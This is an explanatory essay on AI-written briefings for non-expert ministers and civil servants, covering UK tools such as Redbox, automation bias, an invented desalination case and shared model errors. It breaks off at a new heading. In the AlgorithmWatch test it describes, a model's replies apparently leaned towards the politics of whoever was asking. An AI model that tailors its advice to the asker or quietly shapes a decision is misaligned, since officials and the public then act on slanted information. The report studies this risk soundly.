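# AI briefings for non-expert public officials and the risk of handing decisions to machines

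## What an AI briefing is and when it becomes a decision

An AI briefing is a short document, written in whole or in part by an AI system, that sets out for a public official what a decision is about, what the evidence shows and what the options are. The system is nearly always a large language model (LLM), which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Officials relied on summaries long before LLMs existed, so the worry about AI briefings is fairly narrow. At some point a summary may start to determine the official's decision instead of informing it, and it is hard to see from outside when that has happened.

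It is also hard to establish how common the practice is. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation based largely on unnamed interviewees, reports that LLMs now summarise ministers' briefings in the British government. The European Commission's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), which draws on 31 interviews, also found civil servants using generative AI to summarise reports. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) quotes a UK government spokesperson as saying that the technology secretary and the AI minister do not personally use chatbots for ministerial work, and that ministers make the final decisions. These accounts are compatible, because a minister who never uses a chatbot can still read a briefing that officials drafted with one.

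### How a file becomes a decision

In a British department, specialists may work on a file for weeks or months before a policy official condenses it into a "submission", the formal note that asks a minister to decide. According to *Making decisions in government*, a guide from the London think tank Institute for Government, a submission typically explains why the minister must decide, sets out several options with their risks and benefits, and recommends a course of action. Officials usually attach the evidence as an annex. In *Submissions of authority*, Greenway (2017), writing from experience as a civil servant, describes a three-page note that has to get past the press office, finance, the economists and others before it reaches the minister.

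Then it reaches the private office, the small team of civil servants around each minister. According to the Institute for Government's *Ministers' private offices*, these staff check the quality of the advice, summarise papers and choose which ones the minister sees first, and many private secretaries add their own thoughts. Special advisers, the minister's political appointees, comment too. In the Institute's *Handling submissions as a special adviser*, one says that 30 to 50 submissions could arrive in a day.

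The minister therefore ends up reading a summary of a summary. David Davis, a former Brexit secretary, complained to the Institute for Government about ten-page documents that arrived under a two-page summary, then a one-page summary, then a private secretary's handwritten note. He called it "information control". George Eustice, a former environment secretary, warned against submissions that offer three options, two that make no sense and a third that officials want. Greenway points out that no minister has ever read every word of every annex, and that papers often arrive so late that the minister must accept a delay or "be bounced into the pre-cooked recommendation". These problems existed before anybody in government had a chatbot. An AI briefing can replace one of these layers of human summary or add another on top, so a fair judgement must compare it with those layers, not with a minister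 who reads the whole file.

### Who reads it, and what they need to know

A rotating official is a public office-holder, elected or appointed, who changes posts too often to become expert in each. Ministers are the clearest example. Generalist civil servants move from working on prisons to working on ports, and armed forces and foreign ministries post officers and diplomats for a few years at a time. The term also covers part-time councillors, although their difficulty is mainly that they vote on planning and budgets after a day's work elsewhere.

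Nobody expects these officials to be specialists. "You are not there as an expert in the department," Sir Patrick McLoughlin, a former cabinet minister, told the Institute for Government. He said the civil service has the experts, and the minister makes a political decision on the options. A minister deciding on a desalination plant does not need to know how a membrane removes salt from seawater. They do need to know exactly what they are deciding, which options others have already ruled out, which facts the decision depends on and how sure the specialists are of them, who will bear the cost, and whom to call if a number looks odd.

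Noticing that a number looks odd requires a rough idea of the right one. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* warns that LLMs' wrong answers often sound plausible and that detecting them takes knowledge of the subject. Officials who rotate between posts are therefore the least equipped to notice errors in a quick summary, even though they have the most to gain from one.

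### How a language model makes a summary

Most government tools of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which the software first fetches passages from chosen documents and the model then writes its answer from them. Redbox is a well-documented example. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built it for civil servants and, according to *Building better government*, the incubator's list of its projects, gave it to more than 6,000 users before retiring it in 2025. The trade department ran its own version, and the Department for Business and Trade's *DBT: Redbox* (2025), a public transparency record, has enough detail to follow the process. The model behind it, Claude 3 Sonnet, is now several generations old, but the sequence is still a common one:

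1. The software cuts the documents into short passages.
2. A separate "embedding" model turns each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The official types a request. The software works out whether it calls for a summary, a search or a conversation, and turns the request into a list of numbers as well.
4. The software compares the request with the passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), where a and b are the two lists. It is 1 when the lists point the same way and near 0 when they have nothing in common. The trade department's team set a threshold of 0.65, and passages that score lower go no further.
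5. The LLM receives the request together with the surviving passages and writes the answer a fragment of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation.
6. The software attaches citations, so that the reader can open the source.

A high retrieval threshold keeps irrelevant text out, which is why the team chose it, but it can also exclude relevant passages that use different words from the request. Newer models can take in a file of several hundred pages whole, so they don't need retrieval for a file of that size, but they must still select what to include in a two-page briefing.

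Additions can arise when the model writes the briefing, because it produces likely text and a likely sentence may have no basis in the file (this is usually called hallucination). Others come from sources outside the file. The trade department's tool, for example, could also draw on gov.uk and Wikipedia.

Distortion is harder to notice. If the software splits a document between a figure and the condition attached to it, the briefing may include the figure without the condition. The wording of the request can also affect the result. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a working paper from AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin and Zurich, describes a small test in which a model drafted replies to two German politicians who had asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supports. The reply to a centre-left office favoured strong regulation and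 the reply to a centre-right office favoured caution, both with "Medium confidence". The two emails also set out opposite worries, so the politicians' names alone may not explain the difference. AlgorithmWatch also notes that similar changes elsewhere had no such effect. Still, some guidance advises officials to add such context to a request, including which minister the text is for, though AlgorithmWatch could not establish how often they do so.

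When citations work, a reader can use them to catch inventions in a summary, and sometimes distortions, but not omissions, because a missing point has no citation to follow. Citations also take work to get right. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* describes adding references, and making sure they came through correctly, as its team's main contribution to an early version.

Choosing what goes into a draft is already a judgement, which weakens a common defence of AI drafting. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, has argued that AI should support basic research and writing so that public servants can concentrate on judgement, as Lynch reports in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. The Institute for Government warns that an official who does not question an LLM's draft may pass on a ranking of political principles that the minister would reject. It adds, fairly, that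 human drafters also make mistakes and have biases, and that checking an LLM's work is much like checking a colleague's.

### Four uses

An official's control over a briefing depends on what they ask the system to do. For a *summary*, the official hands over a file and the software selects what to include. In *question answering*, the official chooses the topics, which gives them more control, but they will miss questions they don't know to ask. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, described something close to question answering when he told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts. In reply to a request from AlgorithmWatch, his ministry said he had not used chatbots as minister.

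A *recommendation* goes further, because the system scores, ranks or proposes options while a person formally decides. The general term for such a system is a decision aid, which also covers older statistical software that makes recommendations without an LLM. *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (Eichler, 2026) describes an English prototype that sorts householder planning applications, summarises them and gives the planning officer an initial assessment to consider. In an *automated decision*, the output takes effect without a person judging the individual case.

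A machine formally makes a decision only when the decision is automated, and official descriptions rely on that distinction. DSIT, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states in its record of Redbox that the tool has no integration with decision-making. The Department for Business and Trade, which ran software from the same code, acknowledges that outputs "may influence and shape the decision-making process". The second description is better, because a page that an official reads just before choosing is part of how they choose, even if the formal process doesn't include it.

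At its most extreme, this influence becomes de facto delegation, in which a person signs the decision but the machine's output in practice settles it. The signature is poor evidence of whether this has happened. In *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, on the trade department's successor tool, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) remind officials who put an AI summary into a ministerial submission that "their name is on it". The name shows who answers for the text, but not who did the thinking. A rough test is to imagine changing the brief but not the file, then the file but not the brief. If the decision would change only in the first case, the brief has settled it.

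Automation bias is a reader's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other information contradicts it. How strong it is among officials is a question for experiments. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on machine advice that is wrong. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not mention it. Medaglia (2025), as quoted by AlgorithmWatch, also counts failing to look for alternatives as an error of omission. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

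### A desalination plant by Friday

In an invented case, a minister eleven weeks into the job must approve or refuse a desalination plant by Friday. The file is 300 pages long, which would take ten hours to read at two minutes a page, and the minister has one evening. An official asks an LLM tool for two pages on the arguments for and against the plant.

Ten points in the file could change the decision. Eight of them appear unchanged in the brief: the forecast shortfall in a dry year, the construction cost, the plant's electricity demand, the effect of its brine on the seabed, a coastal town's objections, the earliest date for a grid connection, the price of water from a rival reservoir scheme (£1.60 per cubic metre) and the contractor's offer, which expires on Friday.

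The ninth point is in the brief, but it is wrong. The brief gives the cost of the plant's water as £1.10 per cubic metre. According to the file, that figure holds only if the plant runs at full capacity, when each cubic metre carries 65p of fixed cost and 45p of running cost. The engineers expect the plant to run at a third of capacity in normal years, which triples the fixed cost to £1.95 per cubic metre and brings the total to £2.40. The full-capacity condition appears two pages after the £1.10 figure, in a passage the software did not retrieve.

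The tenth point is missing. An annex on leaking mains shows that repairs would close most of the shortfall within four years, but the annex never mentions desalination, so it scored below the threshold.

If the minister approves the plant because £1.10 is less than £1.60, that is an error of commission. If the minister also never asks about leaks because nothing in the brief brings them to mind, that is an error of omission. One approval can involve both errors, but the first is easier to catch. The page cited for the £1.10 does contain that figure, so a quick check would seem to confirm it, but a reader who went on for two pages, or asked an engineer how often the plant would run, would find the problem. The brief gives no source to check about leaks, so catching that error depends on someone knowing enough to ask.

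A minister who discarded the brief because a machine wrote it would lose eight sound points, which is also a failure of appropriate reliance. The two pages contain no recommendation, but they offer only a cheap plant and an expensive reservoir, which leaves little to decide. If the minister would have refused on seeing the £2.40 figure, and nothing else in the 300 pages could have led to a refusal, this is de facto delegation through a summary. The same would have happened if a tired civil servant had copied out the wrong figure, and only testing can show how many of the ten points a human-written brief would have included.

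### Where the views part

Four views compete over cases like this one. Some hold that AI briefings close a real knowledge gap, and that eight correct points by Thursday night are more than a newcomer would otherwise have had. Critics reply that the briefing moves the decision to the machine and that the minister's signature conceals the move. Others would delegate some decisions openly, under stated rules, and stop pretending that a person makes them. The remaining view is that good design keeps the official in charge, for instance by having the minister write down a view before the brief appears. They part on five questions:

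- Are the briefs accurate and even-handed, compared with what officials would otherwise read?
- Do officials defer to them, including when they are wrong?
- Does human review improve the result, or does it add a signature and little else?
- Do officials learn from the briefs, so that the minister in week fifty can spot a figure that got past them in week eleven?
- Can design or rules change the answers to the other four?

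## The case for giving officials AI briefings

The case for AI briefings begins with staffing. Ministers and the officials who advise them change jobs often, so at any moment many of them are deciding on subjects they have only just met. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. Officials change posts faster than they can master a subject.
2. Government loses knowledge each time they move.
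3. The people who could fill the gap at short notice are overloaded, slow, costly or have a stake in the answer.
4. An AI system can go through the whole file in minutes and answer follow-up questions for as long as the official cares to ask.

If all four hold, an official with such a system will usually know more when making a decision than the same official would without it. This claim is comparative, so its supporters don't have to show that an LLM matches a specialist.

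### How often officials change posts

A recent example is Britain in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer and became the fifth prime minister in four years (GZERO Media, 2026). Within a week, about 82 ministers had taken up new roles, and 24 of them had never served in government before, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*. Thirteen of the 22 full cabinet members were in new posts. The Northern Ireland Office got a new secretary of state and two new junior ministers at once, who inherited a politically sensitive bill on the Troubles. The Department for Work and Pensions, by contrast, kept six of its seven ministers.

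Durrant points out in *Burnham’s first reshuffle should resist a sweeping change of junior ministers* that another reshuffle only ten months earlier had left half of all ministers in new jobs. The Institute for Government calculates that the average cabinet minister since 1997 has lasted less than two years in post. Its earlier report, *Government reshuffles*, found that British secretaries of state stayed in post almost a year less on average than their German counterparts. This argument for AI briefings is therefore weaker in Germany than in Britain, though German ministers also spend their first months in the job as beginners.

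Civil servants are supposed to provide the continuity that ministers lack, but in 2019 the Institute for Government's *Moving on* reported that several departments, including the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, lost a quarter of their staff each year. The Treasury's welfare policy team and the housing ministry's homelessness team had changed almost entirely in three years. British officials also changed jobs much faster than officials in other countries.

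That report originally stated that senior civil servants stay in post for less than two years on average. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the figure was how long they had been in post so far. If every senior official stayed exactly four years, and their start dates were evenly spread, a survey on any given day would find them two years into the job on average. Completed stays could therefore be about twice as long as the original wording suggested.

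Turnover has since peaked and fallen. Including both people leaving the civil service and those moving between departments, it was 13.6% in 2021-22 and 12.7% in 2023-24, according to Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) describes a sharp fall since then. The first premise now looks stronger for ministers than for the officials around them. Turnover could rise again, because Burnham has split DSIT's work three ways, and the creation of new departments in 2023 probably caused much of the last jump in transfers.

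### What leaves with them

*Moving on* put the cost of excessive turnover at up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. That is less than £200 a head for a civil service of around half a million people, which would be a minor problem on its own. But the Institute for Government judged the indirect costs to be higher. It blamed changes of leadership for some of the problems with Universal Credit, the overhaul of working-age benefits, and argued that weak institutional memory had damaged policy in other areas.

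Ministers' moves cause a different kind of disruption. Durrant writes that new ministers must learn the portfolio, get to know their officials and outside groups, and work out whether they share their predecessor's priorities, and that the whole department slows down while they do. The Independent complains that ministers move to a new job just as they begin to understand the old one.

The second premise is sound, but it doesn't fit the fourth as well as it first appears to. A new minister can use an LLM with access to the department's archive to find out why a predecessor turned down a scheme, provided somebody recorded the reason. But much of what experienced officials know is never written down. The Institute for Government gives the example of hospital efficiency, where a policy maker needs to know which parts of the system people are currently gaming and how doctors and nurses will react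 to a change. LLMs handle this sort of knowledge poorly because they learn from written material, so an AI briefing can restore only part of what government loses when people change jobs.

A more direct remedy is to move people less often. *Moving on* recommended letting managers give pay rises to high performers, because under the rules at the time officials had to change roles to get one. Durrant advised Burnham to leave most junior ministers where they were. Supporters of AI briefings can accept all of this and still have a case, because some moves will still happen. Prime ministers reshuffle for political reasons and sometimes have no choice, as when a minister resigns or loses their seat. Even a minister who stays for five years starts out new to the job.

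### Who else could brief them

The third premise rests more on reasoning than on numerical evidence. A new minister can ask an official for a note, but the note takes hours or days, and a private office that already receives dozens of submissions a day has to fit it in. Lobbyists know their subject and answer quickly, but they want something from the minister. Consultants charge for their time and take much of what they have learned with them when the contract ends.

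Departments employ specialists, and a minister can call one. The premise is only that specialists are scarce when they are needed, and that a minister may not want to ask the chief engineer a very basic question in front of other people. An LLM is available at eleven at night and does not represent a client with an interest in the decision, although the company that built it may have a stake when the subject is AI regulation or government software.

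An LLM differs from a paper summary mainly in that it can answer follow-up questions. In the invented desalination case, a minister who asked the system how often the engineers expect the plant to run would probably get the passage that the brief left out, because the question closely resembles it. Asking what else could close the shortfall might bring up the annex on leaking mains. The minister still has to think of these questions, though, and a good specialist, if one were available, would answer them at least as well.

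### The tools in use

Redbox had more than 1,000 users in the Cabinet Office and DSIT by late 2024, according to the Institute for Government. Its user base grew about sixfold before its makers retired the code in December 2025. Dennen and Chernbumroong explain that by then the trade department had spent two years adapting its own copy, which it renamed DBT Assist, for staff who handle sensitive material.

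Redbox users began with an open chat, whereas its successor, DBT Assist, offers separate tools for particular jobs. One of them, the Submissions Checker, criticises human-written draft submissions before a minister sees them. The team's own description, published by Apolitical, a network for public servants, quotes a policy adviser who says the checker "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases". The team chose that comment, so it is weak evidence of quality. Using AI to check drafts is quite different from having a minister question the file directly. It may also be safer, since the official who receives the criticism knows the subject and can reject it.

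Other governments have built general assistants. Singapore's Pair Chat helps officials write emails, do research and generate ideas, and a companion tool, Ideathon, lets them adjust how creative the answers are. France has a government system called Albert, which a British official praises in Bowie's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (2026). The same official, quoted under a pseudonym, says many British civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones. If so, counts of approved tools understate how much AI text goes into briefings.

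Most of this use appears to be routine. In a survey of more than 2,000 civil service managers by the FDA, a trade union, nearly two in three had used AI, but nine in ten of those said they used it only for basic administration. Bowie also reports that about 26% of civil servants say AI saves them more than an hour a week. The share is much higher in departments that mainly produce policy. *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, gives 57% for the science and technology department, 54% for business and trade and 50% for the Treasury. Staff who inspect vehicles or see jobseekers face to face have less work that an LLM can do. The people who write briefings for ministers are therefore among the most likely to use one.

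### What ministers do themselves

Peter Kyle, who was technology secretary until September 2025, used ChatGPT for policy advice and to ask which podcasts he should appear on, according to Tech.eu. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used a chatbot for ministerial business at the time of a freedom of information request in April 2026. In Germany, Karsten Wildberger described spending an hour or two a day with a chatbot, but his ministry said he had not used one as minister.

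The British answers depend on the phrase "ministerial business". Kendall has said she uses AI personally but not at work. Narayan uses ChatGPT privately for what he calls "core research" and for background information. Ministers bring what they learn in their own time to work meetings, and a request about ministerial business would not capture this private use.

AI text also reaches politicians through their staff. According to Head Topics, the Mail on Sunday caught a Downing Street aide on a train using ChatGPT to make a speech by Burnham more emotive. The aide was working on rhetoric rather than evidence, but staff could use AI on a briefing in the same way. A few anecdotes can't establish how many ministers get this kind of help, but they are a reason not to assume that a minister who doesn't use AI gets advice prepared without it.

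### The minutes saved

Governments mostly defend these tools by pointing to time saved. In the largest British trial, more than 20,000 civil servants used generative AI for three months and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year, according to the UK government's press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*. Of the participants, 17% reported no saving, though 82% wanted to keep the tools, according to Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*.

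Self-reports are a reasonable way to find out whether staff like a tool but a poor way to measure how long it takes to use, because a person may remember the draft that appeared in ten seconds and forget the twenty minutes spent correcting it. The trade department planned a stricter check for its own trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Morrall, 2025) describes the department's plan to watch colleagues do the same task with and without Copilot, interview staff, and weigh the costs against the benefits.

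The department gave 1,000 staff licences for three months, according to Thomas and Woolgar's *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (2025). The results were more modest than those of the larger trial. Most users saved a little time, with the largest savings on written work, but some other tasks took longer with the tool. Ministers had promised higher productivity. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), the evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had improved it. This does not show that productivity stayed the same, because three months is a short time in which to detect a change in what a policy department achieves.

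The same department ran a trial of its version of Redbox from December 2024 to March 2025. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) was published on 28 September 2026, eighteen months after the trial ended. By then the original Redbox was gone, and the government had merged the department into a larger one that July. According to a second-hand account in Head Topics, Redbox saved time on research but slowed data analysis. If this is right, it slightly strengthens the case for briefings, because preparing a briefing is more like research than data analysis.

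Results from other departments are also mixed. Markson (2026) reports in *Copilot trial* that 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions, mainly in head office, saved an average of 19 minutes a day with Copilot, and that 73% reported better work. In the Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury*, almost two-thirds of users found the tool useful for basic administration, but it had limited value for complex work, partly because of privacy and security restrictions. The British trials date from 2024 and early 2025, and LLMs have improved a great deal since, so the figures may understate what the tools can do now by an unknown amount.

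The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, has criticised this kind of evidence. According to Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, the institute complains that most studies measure time or cost but not whether services improved, many leave out the lifetime cost of the technology, and few follow its use over time. It also objects to selective use of positive findings and to industry involvement in research. The announcement of the 26 minutes a day quotes the head of Microsoft UK praising the results, which doesn't prove the figure wrong but does mean that the seller helped to present it. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) partly agrees with the institute, acknowledging that teams often had difficulty showing the value of their projects early on.

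A more basic limitation of these figures is that they mostly describe the people who write documents, while the argument for briefings is about the people who read them. Officials could save twenty-six minutes on emails and drafts whether the minister's understanding of the desalination plant improved, worsened or stayed the same. A more relevant trial would give newcomers the same file and one evening to study it, provide half of them with an LLM, and then question them all about the decision.

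The time officials save could help ministers indirectly. The Institute for Government hopes that officials will use it to visit the front line and build networks, and so gather the unwritten knowledge that LLMs lack. That would strengthen the weakest part of the argument, but only if officials spend the time that way. The trade department did not find any gain in productivity, so there is little reason to assume that they do.

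### Better questions or talking points

The Institute for Government broadly favours the technology and expects tools such as Redbox to dramatically reduce the time a minister needs to learn about a new topic. But it also warns that they could supply a minister with "superficial talking points on any conceivable topic", which the minister then becomes too attached to. Officials would find it harder to give good advice, and private offices would lose some of their ability to decide what the minister should read first. The Institute responds that better-informed ministers should also be better at challenging officials constructively.

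A superficial point from an AI briefing can do much more damage when a minister states it as a conclusion than when they raise it as a question. Suppose the system tells the minister that the plant's water costs £1.10 per cubic metre, a figure that assumes the plant runs at full capacity. If the minister asks the engineers what the figure assumes, they will explain this within a minute. But if the minister announces that the plant is obviously cheaper than the reservoir, it becomes awkward for anyone to mention the assumption. Ministers were picking up superficial points from newspapers, donors and friends long before chatbots existed.

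The worry about private offices is harder to assess, because ministers and officials will disagree about whether bypassing them is a loss. A minister who shared David Davis's complaint about "information control" would welcome a way to question the full file without going through officials. Officials in the private office would reply that somebody has to decide which of the day's forty papers matters most, and that a minister who spends the evening asking a chatbot about a minor one is not usefully better informed.

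On balance, the reply is convincing for a minister who consults an LLM in addition to officials, as the Institute has in mind when it describes asking one "alongside commissioning an official". It depends on the answers being mostly accurate and on officials still knowing enough to correct the ones that aren't, although the Institute itself fears that LLMs will make such expertise harder to acquire. The reply fails when the minister skips the meeting with the engineers because he or she already has an answer, which a busy minister on a deadline has an obvious reason to do.

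## The case that the briefing takes the decision

Even a minister who keeps the meeting with the engineers will probably ask them about whatever the brief mentioned. Critics of AI briefings start from this point. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

1. A non-expert cannot see what a summary leaves out.
2. Whoever selects the facts and options largely fixes the choice.
3. If a machine does the selecting, the official's signature is a formality.

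An AI briefing can settle an official's decision even if every sentence in it is true.

### From selection to decision

The first step is hard to dispute. A water engineer would notice that the desalination brief never mentions leaking mains, but a minister eleven weeks into the job probably wouldn't.

Officials can check the summary before they act on it, but only against the source material they read. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes how the British government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes. The sorting took about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking it. That is less than 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. They could have compared the themes with a sample, which would expose a badly drawn theme but could easily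 miss a point that only a dozen people raised. A tired team sorting by hand would miss things too. Stokel-Walker concludes that once governments use such tools for consequential decisions, the filtering becomes part of the decision.

The second step comes from Herbert Simon, the American economist and political scientist, who argued that attention is scarcer than information in large organisations. On his account, people compare only the few courses of action that come to their notice, and often accept the first that seems good enough. If ministers decide this way, control over the list of options, and even over its order, is a large part of control over the result. A minister who would have preferred fixing the leaks to either the plant or the reservoir can't choose that option if the briefing leaves it out.

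Research on agenda-setting, usually traced to a 1972 study by McCombs and Shaw, makes the related claim that the topics the media make prominent affect what the public thinks is important. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) argues that LLMs can now have this effect. The researchers compared "base" models, trained only to continue text, with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. Each model answered 64 wordings of a question about the best way to deal with climate change, 50 times per wording, and the researchers sorted the answers into 48 topics. They report that the further training narrows the range of solutions, and that specialised models can help preserve a wider range.

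However, the prompts asked for one-sentence answers, and a two-page brief has room for more. Some narrowing is also welcome if it removes bad ideas, but as Peter and colleagues acknowledge, comparing a model with its base version can't show whether the lost ideas were bad.

The third step is too strong. A signature is a formality only if the missing material would have changed the decision and nobody else was going to raise it. In the desalination case, the finance team, the coastal town or an opposition MP might have raised the leaks. Two ministers with the same brief can also choose differently, one picking the reservoir to protect the seabed and the other picking the plant because it would be ready sooner. A brief that leaves out an option limits the decision, sometimes badly, but it takes the decision only when the remaining material supports only one choice. The argument shows that this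 can happen while the paperwork looks normal, but it can't show how often it does.

### Thinking with a chatbot

AlgorithmWatch's April 2026 study of Germany, Switzerland and the UK is the fullest statement of the case as it applies to governments, though it describes its findings as preliminary. It argues that chatbots select what to show, what to leave out and what to present as consensus, and that these selections structure an official's thinking in ways the official may not notice. Checking the facts doesn't solve this, because an accurate answer can still be skewed. The study explicitly does not claim that decision-makers "are totally outsourcing their thinking or decision-making to chatbots".

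Karsten Wildberger's account of how he uses a chatbot shows what this could look like. He gives it unstructured thoughts, asks it to structure them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the result and repeats the process, usually for four or five rounds. By the end, he might find it hard to say which ideas were his. The process shapes his thinking without producing a briefing that officials could check. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, has said he tried an AI tool on a pensions bill and was astonished by what it offered, down to specific wording.

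Outsiders can rarely examine such exchanges. New Scientist obtained seven of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts under freedom of information law, but the British government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* reports that the German chancellery had not yet replied to a request from January. This secrecy makes the claim of hidden influence hard to support or refute.

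AlgorithmWatch's most striking example has the same problem. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that included high rates on some very poor countries that rarely buy American goods. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the rates, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to "solve" trade deficits, though they warned that it was extremely simplistic. AlgorithmWatch calls this an "admittedly unprovable" case of chatbots influencing a government. It is unprovable because officials could have arrived at so simple a formula unaided, or taken it from the same writing on trade that the models learned from. If a chatbot did supply it, the warning got lost before the formula became policy, much as the condition attached to the £1.10 got lost between the file and the brief. Even then, the president would still have made the decision to impose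 tariffs at all.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, try to distinguish getting help from giving up a judgement. They call it delegation when a person asks a system to do the research but keeps the final say over what to believe, and belief offloading when the belief itself comes to depend on the system. Belief offloading has three conditions: the person adopts a claim because of how the system presented it, acts on the claim, and continues to reason from it later. A person can meet the first condition while feeling that they made up their own mind.

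The paper is conceptual and has no data, but the distinction is useful. Its weak point is an example close to a briefing. Guingrich and colleagues say that a person who asks an AI system to collate the arguments for and against a policy is delegating, since that person still decides what to endorse. If the selection argument is right, this is too generous. A minister who receives five arguments for the plant and four against can weigh all nine, but has no control over a tenth that the system left out.

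### Many officials, few models

The influence could be larger when many officials consult the same models. Suppose four departments each ask the same LLM about the plant, and all four send the minister notes in favour. The minister sees four departments agreeing, although the notes may repeat one judgement four times. Someone reviewing only one note couldn't detect this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on regulating generative AI, calls the result "illusory consensus".

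Each department could be acting sensibly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that decision-makers can lower overall welfare by all using the scoring rule that looks best to each of them, because they then fail together. Noisier evaluators who work independently can do better as a group.

Using models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and each pair has correlation r, their average is about as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters.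 For three models with a correlation of 0.77, that is about 1.2.

This figure probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Spiro measures an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any source or bias, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that models can fail together just because the questions are hard, so whether they agree "too much" depends on the baseline. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work, not from these questions.

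Researchers also disagree about open-ended requests, which are closer to a briefing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 such requests to dozens of models. Different models' answers had average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. When they looked at answers to one request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was still about 0.7. Some excess similarity remains, since the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. But neither team collected human answers for comparison, and writing a metaphor about time or a blurb for a phone case is very different from writing about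 water policy. Nobody can yet say whether four LLM-written notes would agree more than four notes by civil servants who went to the same universities and read the same newspapers.

Model errors also have to influence people's judgments before they do harm. Spiro looked for such influence on Metaculus, a forecasting site, by following 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The forecasts moved towards the answers the models would have produced, but Spiro found no clear effect of the models after accounting for the general movement of forecasts towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Unlike a new minister, Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

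Convergence in government may depend on how officials phrase their requests. In one of AlgorithmWatch's tests, the answer seemed to shift with the politician the request mentioned. If that happens in government, departments under different ministers might get different answers. Officials who serve the same minister, and follow advice to name that minister in their requests, could all get the answer that suits them.

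### Dependence on suppliers

Most of the few companies that make these models are American or Chinese, and Dunn treats this as a question of sovereignty. He reports that text written by an LLM has already entered an act of parliament, and that officials used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 Spending Review, which sets their budgets. He concludes that foreign software now helps to decide how much Britain spends on schools, hospitals and border control. Analysing a bid is not the same as granting it, and cabinet ministers argue over these settlements, but the analysis can make a bid look weak before they start.

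Governments have tried to build their own tools, with mixed success. According to AlgorithmWatch, Redbox relied on American models, and it ended sooner because Microsoft made Copilot Chat freely available to many departments. The Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice has a deal with OpenAI for 2,500 staff.

Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, lists outages, sudden changes to a model and pressure from the vendor as risks. For the selection argument, a change to the model matters more than an outage. Officials notice an outage and write the brief themselves, but a supplier's update may change what thousands of briefs include at once, without any official having chosen the change.

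Dunn asked almost everyone he interviewed whether it was paranoid to think that adopting AI wholesale hands power to models built in the US and China. Even the optimists thought the argument was reasonable. Their answers show that informed people take the worry seriously, but not that a supplier has tilted a minister's briefing. A government can also limit its exposure. Switzerland's GovGPT, for example, uses Llama, which Meta released for others to run. Meta can't alter a copy that somebody else holds, although its training choices still affect what the copy tends to leave out.

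### Many small handovers

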